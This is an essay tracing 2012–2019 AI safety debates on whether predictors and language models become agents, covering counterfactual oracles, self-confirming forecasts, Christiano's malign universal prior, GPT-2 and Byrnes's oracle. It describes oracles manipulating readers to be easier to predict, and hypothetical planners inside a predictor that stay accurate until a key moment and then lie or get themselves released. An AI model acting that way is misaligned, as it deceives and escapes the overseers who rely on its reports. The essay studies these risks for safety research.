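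### Who expected a reinforcement learner

Safety researchers of the period seldom said outright that advanced AI would be a reinforcement learner. The expectation shows mostly in their examples. The essay *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?* quotes Karnofsky, now writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explaining the dangers of AI to non-technical readers. His example is a system "designed to learn to behave in a way that maximizes a quantitative 'reward' signal", such as DeepMind's player of Atari video games. He offered it as an illustration rather than a forecast. In 2012, by contrast, he had wanted Google Maps to be the default picture of AI.

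In a January 2019 post, Rohin Shah, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, considered which approach would lead to systems that exceed human performance and wrote, "I would guess reinforcement learning". Reinforcement learning aims to maximize total future reward, which sounds like the objective of an agent with long-range goals. It had also found strategies that people had missed, such as AlphaGo's move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol.

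Shah had doubts about his own guess. The reinforcement learners of the day mostly repeated behaviour that had worked before and did not seem to search for the best action in a new situation. They also learned in episodes, so there was no reason to expect them to plan beyond the end of an episode. Training an AI chief executive this way would require running many companies for years. He suspected that such a job would need a different method, which might not produce a goal-directed system.

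### Do the theorems require goals?

Shah (2019) wrote in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* that when he entered the field, writers on AI risk shared a "pervasive assumption" that any superintelligent agent must maximise some utility function over the long-term future. He said they rarely stated this assumption, so readers did not notice that they could question it.

Part of the support came from coherence arguments. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap to a drink they prefer, can make three swaps and end up with their original drink and three pence less. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a chooser's preferences among gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions of this kind, it acts as though it were maximising the average value of some utility function. On this argument, a superintelligence would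 presumably avoid such losses, so it must be a utility maximiser, and utility maximisers seek resources and resist being switched off.

Shah accepted the theorem and denied the last step. Take a robot that does nothing but twitch. Write h for everything that has happened so far and a for the robot's next action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the robot's program takes action a after h, and 0 otherwise.

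The twitching robot gets the highest possible score, 1, at every step, so it perfectly maximises a utility function. The same construction works for any behaviour. Since even a harmless robot can maximise expected utility, the fact that a system does so cannot show that it is dangerous. The theorem would rule out more behaviour if the utility function could depend only on states of the world, such as how much money somebody owns, but the theorem doesn't require this.

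He still thought people would probably build goal-directed systems, for roughly the economic reasons Gwern gave. But if the reasons were only economic, researchers could look for designs that did the same work without goals. They would not have that option if mathematics required every intelligent machine to have goals, and safety would then depend entirely on choosing the right ones.

The main reply to Shah is that he expected too much of the coherence theorems. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued that the theorems still push systems toward goal-directed behavior, even if they don't prove where a system must end up. One commenter on Shah's argument attributed this push to training, saying that training that grades results penalizes a system that wanders in circles, so a trained system will not end up with a utility function that rewards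 twitching.

This answer seems right for reinforcement learning, where reward depends on results. It does not carry over to a model trained with log loss on fixed data, because that loss does not depend on the results of what the model writes. If an author keeps changing his mind, a good predictor of his prose will also produce text that keeps changing position.

Shah's proposed alternatives were a system that takes instructions in ordinary language and applies common sense to them, a system that accepts correction, and a collection of limited services, none of which was a predictor. A commenter later suggested adding an oracle that never models the effects of its own answers and a model of the world that people could browse like an encyclopedia, both of which are closer to predictors.

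### Drexler's services

The idea of a collection of services came from Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) objected that studies of superintelligence had treated the machine as the mind of a rational agent, a model first devised for human decision-makers. He preferred to start from how developers make AI systems and what the systems are for. Research and development creates products that each perform some task.

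Machines can take over tasks in AI research too, so progress should speed up. In Drexler's picture, many separate systems help people design better ones, and none has to modify itself, whereas the older picture has one machine rewriting its own code. He called the end point comprehensive AI services, a set of services that covers nearly every task, including developing new services. Someone who needs a program to schedule a hospital's operating theatres would ask a development service for one. Agents would be one kind of product among others.

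Drexler and Gwern disagreed about competition. Drexler thought that general agents offered "no compelling value" beyond what services could provide, and that competitive pressure gave people little reason to hand strategic decisions to machines. Amdahl's law suggests that each is right about different kinds of decisions. Requiring a human to approve every trade would ruin a trading firm. But if a company takes a week to approve a factory that will take three years to build, the approval adds about 0.6% to the time. Gwern's examples involve fast decisions. His argument weakens as decisions become slower and rarer, unless the machine's judgement is so much better that people's involvement does harm.

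Drexler still warned that AI services could make dangerous agents easier to build, help malicious people, and supply addictive products.

Drexler also gave learning from text more attention than Shah did. In one chapter he uses machine translation, in which systems learn from open-ended collections of text, to argue that a machine can know a great deal about the world and still stick to a narrow task. In another he proposes using text and video to train models that predict what people would approve of, as a check on other systems. In both cases the predictor is a component of a service. Four years later he wrote that he had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services, and that language models had shown how one general technology could provide many services.

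### The missing step

Gwern's essay and Shah's guess both support some version of the claim that reinforcement learning produces agents. Even if reinforcement learning is enough to produce an agent, which Shah doubted and Drexler argued against, it does not follow that a system without it has no agency. That conclusion needs the further premise that only reward for consequences can make a system choose actions by their consequences, which neither Gwern nor Shah defended.

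Agency did not have to come from reinforcement learning. Long before 2015, Deep Blue chose its chess moves by calculating their consequences, using a search procedure that programmers had written. Tallinn's "master" program, which repeatedly queries an oracle about what to do and carries out the answer, likewise turns a question-answerer into an agent with a few lines of code and no training.

Imitation is the case that matters most for language models. Shah had given a system that learns to imitate another agent as an example of an agent without goals of its own. A commenter objected that if the imitated person is pursuing a goal, the imitator would have to do much the same reasoning to act as that person would in a new situation. Shah replied that borrowed goals should not count in the same way, because the system would drop a goal when the person did. Another commenter pointed out, and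 Shah agreed, that this depends on the system continuing to learn from the person. If training stops while the person is pursuing one goal, the system will probably keep pursuing it after the person switches to another.

A base model has learned from people's writing, its training is over, and the writers cannot correct it. How much it has learned of their planning, as well as their phrasing, depends on the particular model. Among chess networks, Maia and the one trained on Leela's stored games both learned without playing, but only the second became a very strong player.

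In later additions to his essay, Gwern wrote that he had thought it mostly theoretical that a tool might contain a planner until he saw how well GPT-3 could imitate agents "purely by offline self-supervised prediction". He reconciled this with his thesis by counting imitation as a form of reinforcement learning, in which the system learns from a stored batch of other agents' behaviour. On that definition, agency may well require reinforcement learning, but training a language model on human writing would already count as reinforcement learning. Its developers therefore could not assume that leaving out a reward would prevent agency.

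## 2016 to 2019: how an accurate predictor could still do harm

Between 2016 and 2019, Stuart Armstrong and Paul Christiano asked what could go wrong with a system whose only objective is to predict accurately, whereas Gwern and Shah were asking how a system comes to have goals. Armstrong, who had listed precautions for oracles with Bostrom in 2012, worked on predictions that change the event they predict. Christiano, a safety researcher who later worked on language models at OpenAI, argued that a general enough predictor might contain planners. Both arguments apply even when a system is rewarded only for accuracy, which is where the no-harm claim looks strongest.

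### Forecasts that change the outcome

Some forecasts affect the events they predict. A forecast of a bank run, for example, can start one. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), a paper on such forecasts, credits Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke with first raising this problem for oracles, in a 2017 paper that they revised the following year. They started with the oracle discussed in the 2012 debate and shared the worry that most oracles would manipulate their readers to gain control.

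An oracle scored only on accuracy has an incentive to manipulate if its answers affect the outcome, because it can improve its score by choosing an answer that makes the outcome easier to predict.

The following example is invented. Every week an oracle forecasts by how many per cent the price of rice in a town will rise, as a number x from 0 to 4. If nobody reads the forecast, the price rises by 1% on average. If the local paper prints it, shoppers buy early and merchants set their prices by the printed figure. The average rise is then

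1 + 0.5x

and the result becomes less erratic as x goes up, with a variance of

0.25(4 − x)².

The oracle's loss is the squared difference between forecast and outcome. On average this equals the squared gap between the forecast and the average outcome, plus the variance:

L(x) = 0.25(x − 2)² + 0.25(4 − x)².

| Printed forecast | Average rise | Squared gap | Variance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
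| 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A system that tries every x and keeps the one with the lowest expected loss will forecast 3%. The price then rises by 2.5% a week on average, which more than triples it in a year, whereas weekly rises of 1% would increase it by about two thirds. The forecast is half a point too high on average, but it has the lowest expected loss because it makes the price steadier.

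Now suppose a training program repeatedly moves the system's forecast to the latest average rise. If the system forecasts 1 for many weeks, the rise averages 1.5, so the program moves the forecast to 1.5. The next average is 1.75. The distance from 2 halves each time, and the forecast settles at 2, where the rise also averages 2. This is a self-confirming prediction, which comes true because the paper printed it. The loss is 1, twice what it would be at 3, but training keeps the forecast at 2.

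The corrections hold the outcome y fixed, so the slope of (x − y)² is 2(x − y), which averages zero at x = 2. The slope of L(x), which includes the forecast's effect on the price, is x − 3. At x = 2 it equals −1, so a higher forecast would lower the loss. Both systems raise the price of rice without having any preference about it, but only a procedure that accounts for the forecast's effect on shoppers will move from 2 to 3.

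### Scoring only the unread answers

Armstrong and O'Rorke's main remedy was the counterfactual oracle. A random device sometimes erases the oracle's answer before anyone can see it, and the oracle is scored only on those occasions. Because its answer can't affect its score when people read it, its best policy is to answer as if nobody will. In the rice example it forecasts a 1% rise, which is the average in weeks when nobody sees the forecast.

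When the paper does print the 1, the rise averages 1.5 and the expected loss is 2.5. Of the three systems, the counterfactual oracle is the least accurate about the weeks when people use it, and it disturbs the price least.

Their other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits how much information an answer can carry. An oracle that must choose one of eleven listed numbers conveys at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, while one that can write 2,000 characters, using only letters and spaces, conveys up to about 9,500 bits. One of those many possible messages might persuade the reader to release the oracle, or to falsify the price records so that every forecast looks perfect, but a list of eleven numbers is very unlikely to contain such a message. The limit does little about self-confirming predictions, because an oracle restricted to the whole numbers from 0 to 4 can still forecast 3 when publishing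 that forecast would make it come true.

Both designs gave the oracle a utility function. Christiano asked whether it needed one, or whether a plain sequence predictor would do. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, replied that a predictor would do. The system sees a series of observations and predicts the next one. Sometimes the operators erase its prediction, and a special message e then enters the record. Whether or not an erasure is coming, the system outputs its best prediction of the next observation given the history h followed by e. If the operators have set this up properly, then for any two predictions p and p′,

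P(next observation | h, e, p) = P(next observation | h, e, p′).

In other words, after an erasure it makes no difference what the erased prediction was.

Armstrong thought the counterfactual forecast was also easier to interpret, because it describes what would have happened if nobody had seen it. An ordinary predictor whose forecasts people read has to find a forecast that is still the best estimate once it has been announced, and unless its users understand the world very well, they have no idea what that forecast will be. The difference between the two forecasts, which are 2 and 1 in the rice example, is a rough measure of how much the ordinary one manipulates its readers.

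He extended the idea to systems that act. Designers who do not want a machine to interfere with its shutdown button can have it work out how likely someone would be to press the button if the machine took some default action. The machine then scores every possible action using that probability, so blocking the button does not improve an action's score.

In the 2017 version of the problem, the harm came from an oracle with a motive. The 2019 version does not require an agent and can arise in a system that only predicts the next item in a sequence, as a language model does. Ordinary language-model training uses fixed data, so such a model's predictions can become self-fulfilling only after its developers release it and people act on its output.

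### Two objections to the counterfactual oracle

Armstrong's condition can fail when several oracles learn from one another's effects. Suppose two counterfactual oracles forecast the price of rice, and the newspaper prints one oracle's forecast whenever the operators erase the other's. The first oracle is scored only in weeks when its own forecast is erased. In those weeks shoppers have read the second oracle's forecast, b, so the first learns to output 1 + 0.5b. Likewise, the second learns to output 1 + 0.5a, where a is the first oracle's forecast. Both equations hold only if a = b = 2, so the oracles again make a self-confirming prediction.

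The result is worse if each oracle reasons that the other, having the same design, will give the same answer it does. Each then does best by forecasting 3, the value that minimises L(x). Erasing every oracle's answer at the same time brings the forecast back to 1, but this requires someone to know about all the relevant oracles, including those that other companies run.

The other objection is that the method is less useful because people have to do without the answer whenever the operators erase it. This may be acceptable. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers a predictor that predicts what a person would write after thinking for a year in a sealed room. A counterfactual oracle could make this prediction. If the operators erase one answer in ten, somebody spends the year thinking one time in ten, and the other nine answers arrive at once. But the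 method needs a person who can do the work. If nobody could solve the problem in a year, the oracle learns at best to predict failed attempts. If the question is whether a dam will fail, the operators have to do without one warning in ten so that they can score the oracle on outcomes its predictions didn't influence.

The oracle's answers also describe what would happen in the town if no forecast were printed. Once every merchant sets prices by the forecast, a week without one may bring confusion, and the oracle will predict that confusion.

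### What a score for accuracy rewards

Armstrong described an ordinary predictor's output as self-confirming, reasoning that only self-confirming predictions are correct. In the rice example, however, the system with the lowest loss chose a forecast that did not come true on average. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues proved that this is the usual result in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023).

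A scoring rule S gives a forecaster a score that depends on the reported probabilities p and on what happens. Write S(p, q) for the average score if the true probabilities are q. The rule is proper if

S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q,

so that someone who believes q can never gain by reporting anything else. The logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome is a proper score, and it is the log loss of language-model training with the sign reversed. The definition assumes that the report leaves q alone. If a report p changes the true probabilities to f(p), the forecaster's average score is S(p, f(p)). An honest report is then one for which f(p) = p, which Oesterheld and colleagues call a fixed point.

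They showed that for any strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases with a single fixed point in which a different report scores higher. If f is a smooth function chosen at random in a suitable way, the best report is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside reports that give some outcome a probability of exactly zero. Because the rule is proper, moving the report slightly away from a fixed point loses almost no score through inaccuracy. But the move also changes the world a little, and in one direction this nearly always makes the world slightly easier to predict. For rice, that direction is from 2 towards 3.

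Choosing a better scoring rule helps only in part. With two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that bring the best report as close to honesty as desired, but these rules penalize a small error at one probability vastly more than the same error at another. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can bring the best report arbitrarily close to honesty. In their simulations with five outcomes and 948 random versions of f, the best report was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities, on a scale where two opposite certainties are about 1.4 apart.

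Their illustration is a newspaper whose AI publishes a probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers react, and the true probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run are all correct once published. A system that repeatedly corrects its forecast ends at 10% if it starts at 50%, and at 90% if it starts at 70%. A forecast of 100% has the lowest expected squared error. If the newspaper prints it, the probability of a run is 94.6% and the expected error is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for a forecast of 10% or 90%. How likely the bank is to survive therefore depends on how the forecaster learned and where it started.

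Oesterheld and colleagues preferred methods that repeatedly correct a forecast while holding the outcome constant. Under suitable conditions these methods arrive at a fixed point, but they do not select it to serve any purpose. That is an advantage over a system that seeks out whatever is easiest to predict, although if the forecast for a bank started at 70%, the result could be just as bad for its customers. In 2019, writers disputed whether ordinary training by gradient descent could produce a system that steers its readers.

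The problem also affects Karnofsky's tool, which ranks actions by their predicted results. People see only the result of the action they take, so a predictor scored on accuracy does better by making an action with an easily predicted result look attractive. *Joint Scoring Rules* recounts that Othman and Sandholm proved an impossibility result in 2010 for choosing the best action from such forecasts. Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that the forecasts can be accurate if the decision maker sometimes picks at random among all the actions, including the bad ones. In 2020, Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed another solution, in which the predictor chooses the action and is rewarded in proportion to the result, which turns it into an agent with its user's goals.

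*Joint Scoring Rules* proposes making several predictors compete in a zero-sum game. A more predictable world would then raise every predictor's accuracy without putting any of them ahead. Using several predictors can therefore make self-confirming forecasts more or less likely, depending on the scoring rule.

### Planners inside a predictor

Christiano's 2016 argument is about a predictor that nobody could build. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed an ideal method of prediction that considers every possible computer program. A program L bits long gets a weight of 2^(−L). The probability of a string of data s is the total weight of the programs that output it,

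M(s) = Σ 2^(−L),

and the probability that the next bit is 1 is M(s1) / (M(s0) + M(s1)). If only two programs still fit the data, a 100-bit program that continues with 0 and a 103-bit program that continues with 1, the shorter one has eight times the weight, and the method gives 0 a probability of 8/9. The weights M are called the universal prior. The ideal agent AIXI, over which Karnofsky and Yudkowsky had argued, uses a predictor of this kind.

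This predictor has no goals, because it only adds up weights. Christiano argued that some of the programs it adds up would contain beings that do have goals. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a later post that sets out his argument for newcomers, gives roughly these steps:

1. A short program can simulate a whole universe. The rules of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off, take only a few bytes. With a starting pattern and an instruction for reading off a result, the post's estimate for a universe that develops intelligent life is about 16 bytes, or 10 to 1,000 bytes to be cautious.
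2. The weights take no account of running time. Some simulated universes can therefore run long enough for beings with preferences to evolve and spread.
3. These beings discover that their universe has simple laws. They infer that a universal predictor in some other world would give weight to the program that simulates them, and that what they do can affect its predictions.
4. If they want influence over that other world, they work out which data its inhabitants would use the predictor on when making an important decision. They then write correct continuations of those data wherever a short program would be likely to read them.
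5. Their program matches the data and keeps its weight. When the decision comes, they write something false. If people were asking which program to run next, for example, the beings might write themselves into our world.

The argument only requires the beings' program to be short compared with others that predict equally well. When the task is to predict a camera's signal, the main rival is a program that simulates our universe and outputs what the camera records. But that program must also specify where in the universe to read, and picking out one camera among so many places takes a lot of bits. The beings' program can save some of those bits, because the beings work out for themselves which cameras matter.

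*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* estimates this saving. Perhaps one world in a million to one in a billion uses a version of the prior that favours these particular beings, and perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. By concentrating on those cases, the beings gain a factor of between a billion and a trillion, or 30 to 40 bits. These figures are guesses, and the argument depends on whether the beings save more bits than it takes to specify their universe and a place in it to read from.

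### Replies to Christiano

In Christiano's story, a program that outputs honest predictions and later a lie need not be longer than one whose predictions are always honest, because the lie isn't written into the program. The program specifies only a starting pattern and some laws, and the lie comes from the beings' own planning.

Another reply is that civilisations with different goals would cancel out each other's efforts. But the weights fall off so steeply with length that one simple universe might dominate any given decision. Alternatively, a hundred rival civilisations could each try with a probability of 1%.

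A critic raised a more serious objection in the discussion of *response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, pointing out that the beings cannot see which part of their world the program reads from. In a small machine with 80 output instructions, each of which may write 0, write 1 or do nothing, there are 3⁸⁰ possible arrangements, and nothing inside the simulated world distinguishes them. The critic argued that however intelligent the beings are, their guesses can be no better than chance.

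Christiano agreed that the beings could not know where the program would read its output, but thought they did not need to. They could write their message in many places at once, in giant clumps of matter or through physics experiments of unprecedented energy. He thought a program was more likely to read from one of these than from some camera on Earth, whose makers had not considered that a program might read it. The beings also did not have to act every time, since acting with a probability of only 1% reduces the program's weight by about 7 bits. The critic replied that each step replaced sensible behaviour with a random choice. Christiano's argument about cameras seems stronger to me, because the honest program has to find its output channel too. But he had to assume that the beings care a great deal about worlds they will never see.

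In *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, one side held that the argument requires a gap between the computing power needed to use the prior and the computing power needed to understand it well enough to manipulate it. The other side thought such gaps were common, because algorithms that solve the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, one sceptic partly accepted the argument. The writer had thought that if the universal prior takes a possibility seriously, so should we. The writer changed position because Solomonoff's method, unlike us, has no built-in expectation of running on a computer inside the world it predicts, and needs extra bits to learn this. That could favour the beings' hypothesis, because they are looking for exactly such predictors. The writer still listed many obstacles. The beings'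 universe must be simple, evolve life fairly early, and have a great deal of spare computing power. Their hypothesis also loses weight whenever an important moment passes without interference. The writer guessed that the prior "probably isn’t malign 'in practice'".

### From the ideal predictor to a trained network

No computer can run Solomonoff's method, and *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* left open whether the argument applies to approximations. A commenter proposed a version that considers only programs below a set length and running time. It would still predict well, because its total loss over all the data would exceed that of any program it considers by at most roughly that program's length in bits.

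Others were not reassured, because this limit applies only to the total loss. Giving the true outcome a probability of one in a thousand adds about 10 bits to the loss. If the best honest program is a megabyte long, the limit is about 8 million bits, which allows several hundred thousand errors of that size. If one of the programs were a planner, it would need only one such error, at the right moment, to do harm.

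A limit on running time removes the strangest part of Christiano's story, since a program that must answer quickly cannot simulate a universe from its beginning. A trained language model has a similar limit because it does a fixed amount of calculation for each token. Gradient descent also adjusts a single network rather than weighing all possible programs, so the claim that such beings must be somewhere in the mixture has no direct counterpart in a language model.

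A smaller worry carries over to neural networks. A system that predicts well because it is planning for a later opportunity has the same record on past data as one that simply predicts well, so the training loss does not distinguish them. Christiano's beings had a whole universe in which to evolve, whereas a neural network would have to develop such a planner during training. In 2019, writers on inner optimisers asked whether that could happen.

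## 2019: GPT-2 and the first proposals for safe AI built by self-supervised learning

Christiano and Armstrong had analysed hypothetical predictors. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced a real one, GPT-2, in *Better language models and their implications*. Over the following months, a few safety writers asked whether such a system could be a safe route to powerful AI.

### What OpenAI announced

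OpenAI trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To keep the quality up, OpenAI used only pages linked from Reddit posts with a score of at least 3. GPT-2 had the same design as the first GPT but more than ten times the parameters and training data.

OpenAI then tested the model on tasks for which it had no special training, and it beat several records.

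| Test | GPT-2 | Previous record | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd Schema (what a pronoun refers to) | 70.70% | 63.7% | over 92% |
| LAMBADA (the last word of a passage) | 63.24% | 59.23% | over 95% |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 93.30% | 85.7% | 96% |
| WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles), perplexity | 18.34 | 39.14 | unknown |

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average log loss, so lower is better. The sentence about the dog and the cat has an average loss of 1.80, so its perplexity is about 6. The drop from 39.14 to 18.34 means that, on a geometric average, GPT-2 gave the right word roughly twice as much probability as the previous best model did.

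OpenAI attributed this to the many accidental demonstrations on the web. A page that quotes a French sentence and then gives the English demonstrates translation, and a model that lowers its loss on such pages has to learn something about translating. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) tested GPT-2 on CoQA, a set of questions about documents. It scored 55 out of 100, matching or beating three of four comparison systems, without using any of the test's 127,000 or more training examples. They also found that scores rose with the logarithm of the model's size, so each doubling brought roughly the same gain.

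GPT-2 was well behind specialised systems at summarising, translating and answering questions. It wrote about fires burning under water and changed the subject without reason. About half of its attempts on popular topics such as Brexit were reasonable, but it could do badly on technical ones. OpenAI still expected its scores to keep rising with more data and computing power, which counted against the claim that training models to predict would not lead to capable AI.

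OpenAI named four malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam or phishing. It said there might be others it could not foresee. All four require a person with bad intentions, and the announcement does not discuss a model that pursues its own goals. Karnofsky had worried about the same kind of misuse of his tool in 2011, on a larger scale.

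Because of these dangers, OpenAI withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and published a much smaller model instead. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that other researchers could reproduce the work. In May it released a version with 345 million parameters, partly because it thought many others could already build something similar, and shared the two larger versions with selected partners. Shevlane later used this staged release as a case study in an Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work.

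### A hierarchy of imitated researchers

In *Implications of GPT-2*, a short forum post, a user called Gurkenglas was more hopeful, suggesting that a stronger version of GPT-2 might be able to write one side of a Turing test transcript, with a human judge writing the other. If the judge could not tell the model's lines from a person's, people could use the model to imitate safety researchers and set a hierarchy of these imitations to work on making AI safe.

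The hierarchy comes from Christiano, who described it in 2016 and called it HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Its definition refers to itself:

HCH(Q) = the answer a person gives to question Q when the person can put further questions to HCH.

Nobody can build this exactly, so Christiano also defined a version that uses a predictor P:

HCHᴾ(Q) = P's prediction of the answer the person would give to Q when the person can put further questions to HCHᴾ.

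With a language model as P, it would work like this:

1. A researcher asks whether some training method is safe.
2. The model predicts how that researcher would go about answering. The predicted text begins by splitting the question into smaller ones, such as what the method rewards and whether the system could earn the reward by cheating.
3. The surrounding program sends each smaller question to a fresh copy of the model, which again predicts what the researcher would write and may ask smaller questions still.
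4. At the bottom the questions are simple enough to answer directly. The answers go back up, and each copy uses those it receives to finish its own.

If every copy asks five questions and the chain goes six levels down, the program runs 5 + 25 + … + 15,625 = 19,530 imitations. If each does an hour of the researcher's work, the total is nearly ten years of work. Gurkenglas pointed out that generating text takes far less computing than training the model, so the imitations would take relatively little computing once the model existed.

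The earlier debate about oracles had mostly missed this use for prediction. The system draws its judgement from a person, and no part of it needs a utility function. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a fair account of his views, gives the aim of his wider programme as building arbitrarily powerful assistants that can compete with unsafe AI and only try to help their operators. His hopes for HCH were cautious. He said that the hierarchy could not be more capable than the predictor inside it, and he guessed that the version built on a plain predictor would be less capable. He also saw a conflict between safety and capability, since a person who is more guarded with the machine's answers gets less out of it.

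Another difficulty is that a half-hour chat with a machine can show a judge whether it sounds human but not whether it can do original research. Also, if one imitation in a hundred gets its answer wrong, about 195 of the 19,530 answers are wrong, and the copies above have to catch the errors. Byrnes, who considered this kind of scheme later, doubted that work divides so neatly. In his experience, ten engineers can design something that none of them could design alone, but only because they constantly explain things to one another and end up with overlapping knowledge of the whole. A hundred engineers with a tenth of the time each would fail.

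A commenter asked why GPT-2 did not count as a utility maximiser, given that training minimised a loss. Gurkenglas replied that training adjusts weights to improve a score and does not involve choosing actions by their predicted results. Gurkenglas added that intelligence would come from the data, because a model predicts a speaker better if it can tell how intelligent the speaker is, and that a model bad at judging this would produce buzzwords.

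The questioner then described how a pure predictor might still do damage. Suppose training happens to produce a system that aims to minimise the expected loss on its present prediction. Suppose also that one possible output would lead people to run the system 999 more times on inputs it cannot distinguish from the present one, and that this output would score perfectly in all those runs. If the system is the kind that gives this output, it should think there is a 99.9% chance that it is in one of those 999 runs. The output therefore has a very low expected loss, however harmful it is.

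Gurkenglas answered that there is no loss after training, because there is no true next word to compare the output with. During training, a system with this habit would do worse, because its outputs do not affect which text comes next. The questioner eventually decided the worry was about inner optimisers. That seems right, since the story starts by assuming the system has a certain goal, and log loss on fixed data gives no particular reason to expect that goal.

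### Sorting lists and judging words

Others in the thread doubted that GPT-2 was close to imitating a researcher. One commenter was fairly sure it could not even complete "if we sort the list [3,1,2,2] we get [1,". Another replied that the small public version, given that text, produced well-formed lists that were "somewhat more sorted than not".

The sceptic objected that a model could produce sorted-looking lists without being able to sort, because the web has many lists in brackets and "2,3" is probably more common in them than "3,2". The sceptic proposed a harder test, finding the median of five small numbers such as 9, 2, 1, 6 and 8, and predicted that GPT-2 would fail at least one time in five.

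A commenter pointed out that the median test is flawed because its result depends on how a program picks words from GPT-2's probabilities. If the model gives the correct answer, 6, a probability of 0.75, a program that samples will be wrong a quarter of the time, while one that always picks the most probable word will always be right. Nobody in the thread reported running the test. Another commenter cited DeepMind's finding that networks of GPT-2's type, trained on mathematics problems written in ordinary language, solved them far more often than chance.

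In *Two Small Experiments on GPT-2*, a forum user tested the small public model. The first experiment used a dictionary that marks words as positive or negative, such as "grace" and "corruption". The user gave the model 20 questions of the form "Is a [noun] good?" with answers, half of them "Yes" and half "No", then asked it one more. In 40 trials the model answered "No" 37 times, and its accuracy was no better than chance.

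The second experiment used Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, which has many lines of the form "Moloch in …!". Given part of the poem, the model continued the pattern, even when the user changed "Moloch" to "Lomoch" in Ginsberg's lines. But when the user made the same change in the model's own imitation and fed that back, the pattern disappeared. The user concluded that the model had memorised the pattern in training and needed a strong enough reminder of the poem to produce it, rather than working it out from the prompt.

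These were small tests, and the user agreed that they needed more trials. OpenAI had meanwhile shown that GPT-2 could write reviews to match a given star rating after further training on Amazon reviews, so the larger model could learn to handle praise and complaint. Another user later repeated the test of positive and negative words, adding markers between the parts of the question, and reported only a couple of errors. A model's failure on one prompt is therefore weak evidence that it lacks an ability. Hardly anyone had practice writing prompts in 2019, so it was easy to underestimate what these models had learned.

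### Would a much better language model seek resources?

The comments on those two experiments turned into an argument about danger. Someone asked how OpenAI's work could reduce the risk from AI when it seemed more likely to speed AI up. One commenter defended it by imagining a superhuman language model that receives the words "A brilliant solution to the AI alignment problem is…" and continues them. (Alignment is the problem of making an AI's goals match what people want.)

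A second commenter objected that the model would write what an average internet user considers brilliant, and that doing better would lead back to Christiano's programme. The defender suggested a different opening, in which the speaker has won the highest prizes in computing and mathematics and had an insight last night. The defender also argued that GPT-2 was "neutral or good", because it would help with safety if people could radically improve it and would not matter for AGI if they could not. This argument overlooks other uses of a radically better GPT-2. OpenAI had just listed four harmful ones, and people could also use such a model to build agents.

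Another participant said it would be ironic if the machine turned the world into computronium, matter arranged purely for computing, to solve the alignment problem. The defender asked which part of the code would do this. The dispute then went as follows:

- The critic argued that a system able to answer a hard technical question must be able to use resources towards answering it.
- The defender's side replied that using resources is different from getting more of them. The argument for instrumental convergence applies only to systems that choose actions by their consequences and model themselves in their surroundings.
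- The critic said that a system able to answer such questions would probably be one of those.
- The other side pointed to Deep Blue, which examines the consequences of chess moves at a superhuman level and would never take over the world, however much computing power it had. Its options are all chess moves. A language model's options are all next words.

The last reply also applies to a model that knows a lot about computers, including the one it runs on. This knowledge makes no difference unless something connects it to the system's goals, and the log loss doesn't give a better score to words that would get the model more hardware.

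The defenders had the better argument about the model on its own, but their comparison with chess works less well for what people can do with its output. Unlike chess moves, words can describe nearly anything, including a computer program that rents more servers. No next word will seize resources unless someone runs the words as instructions. Tallinn had already described a "master" program that would run an oracle's answers this way. One participant came close to this point by suggesting that a powerful model that was not an agent could still produce dangerous information by accident.

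The defender thought a different counterargument, drawn from Christiano's line of thought, was the most serious. A model that predicts people who plan may have to do some planning itself, and a search for good ways to do that could produce a planner with goals of its own. The defender called this the biggest worry about a superhuman language model.

Someone also tried the small GPT-2 on a story about letting an AI out of its box. The model produced a rambling tale with a man-eating monster and a woman with a gun.

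### Byrnes's oracle with no idea of itself

Byrnes was the first of these writers to work out a design in some detail. His first attempt, *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (22 July 2019), proposed training a system on something like all the data on the internet to predict hidden parts from visible ones. He named a future descendant of GPT-2 as one possibility. The system would contain a rich model of the world in which nothing was marked as "me". For example, it might know from the news that a certain supercomputer in Mexico runs a famous AI, without concluding that it was that AI.

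People would question it through a simple program. To cure cancer they would ask for the most probable course of events in which somebody finds a cure:

s* = argmax P(s), over all scenarios s in which somebody cures cancer within ten years.

If the scenario describes scientists combining two known therapies, real scientists then try the combination. Byrnes advised asking about a world without AI oracles, so that the system would not be predicting its own answers.

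The formula resembles that of Karnofsky's tool, which ranked actions by usefulness, but Byrnes's system ranks scenarios by probability. This gives some protection against perverse answers. For example, a plague that kills everyone would also end cancer, but researchers looking for a cure are unlikely to choose one. However, because the system looks for what people would plausibly find, it may miss a cure that nobody would have thought of.

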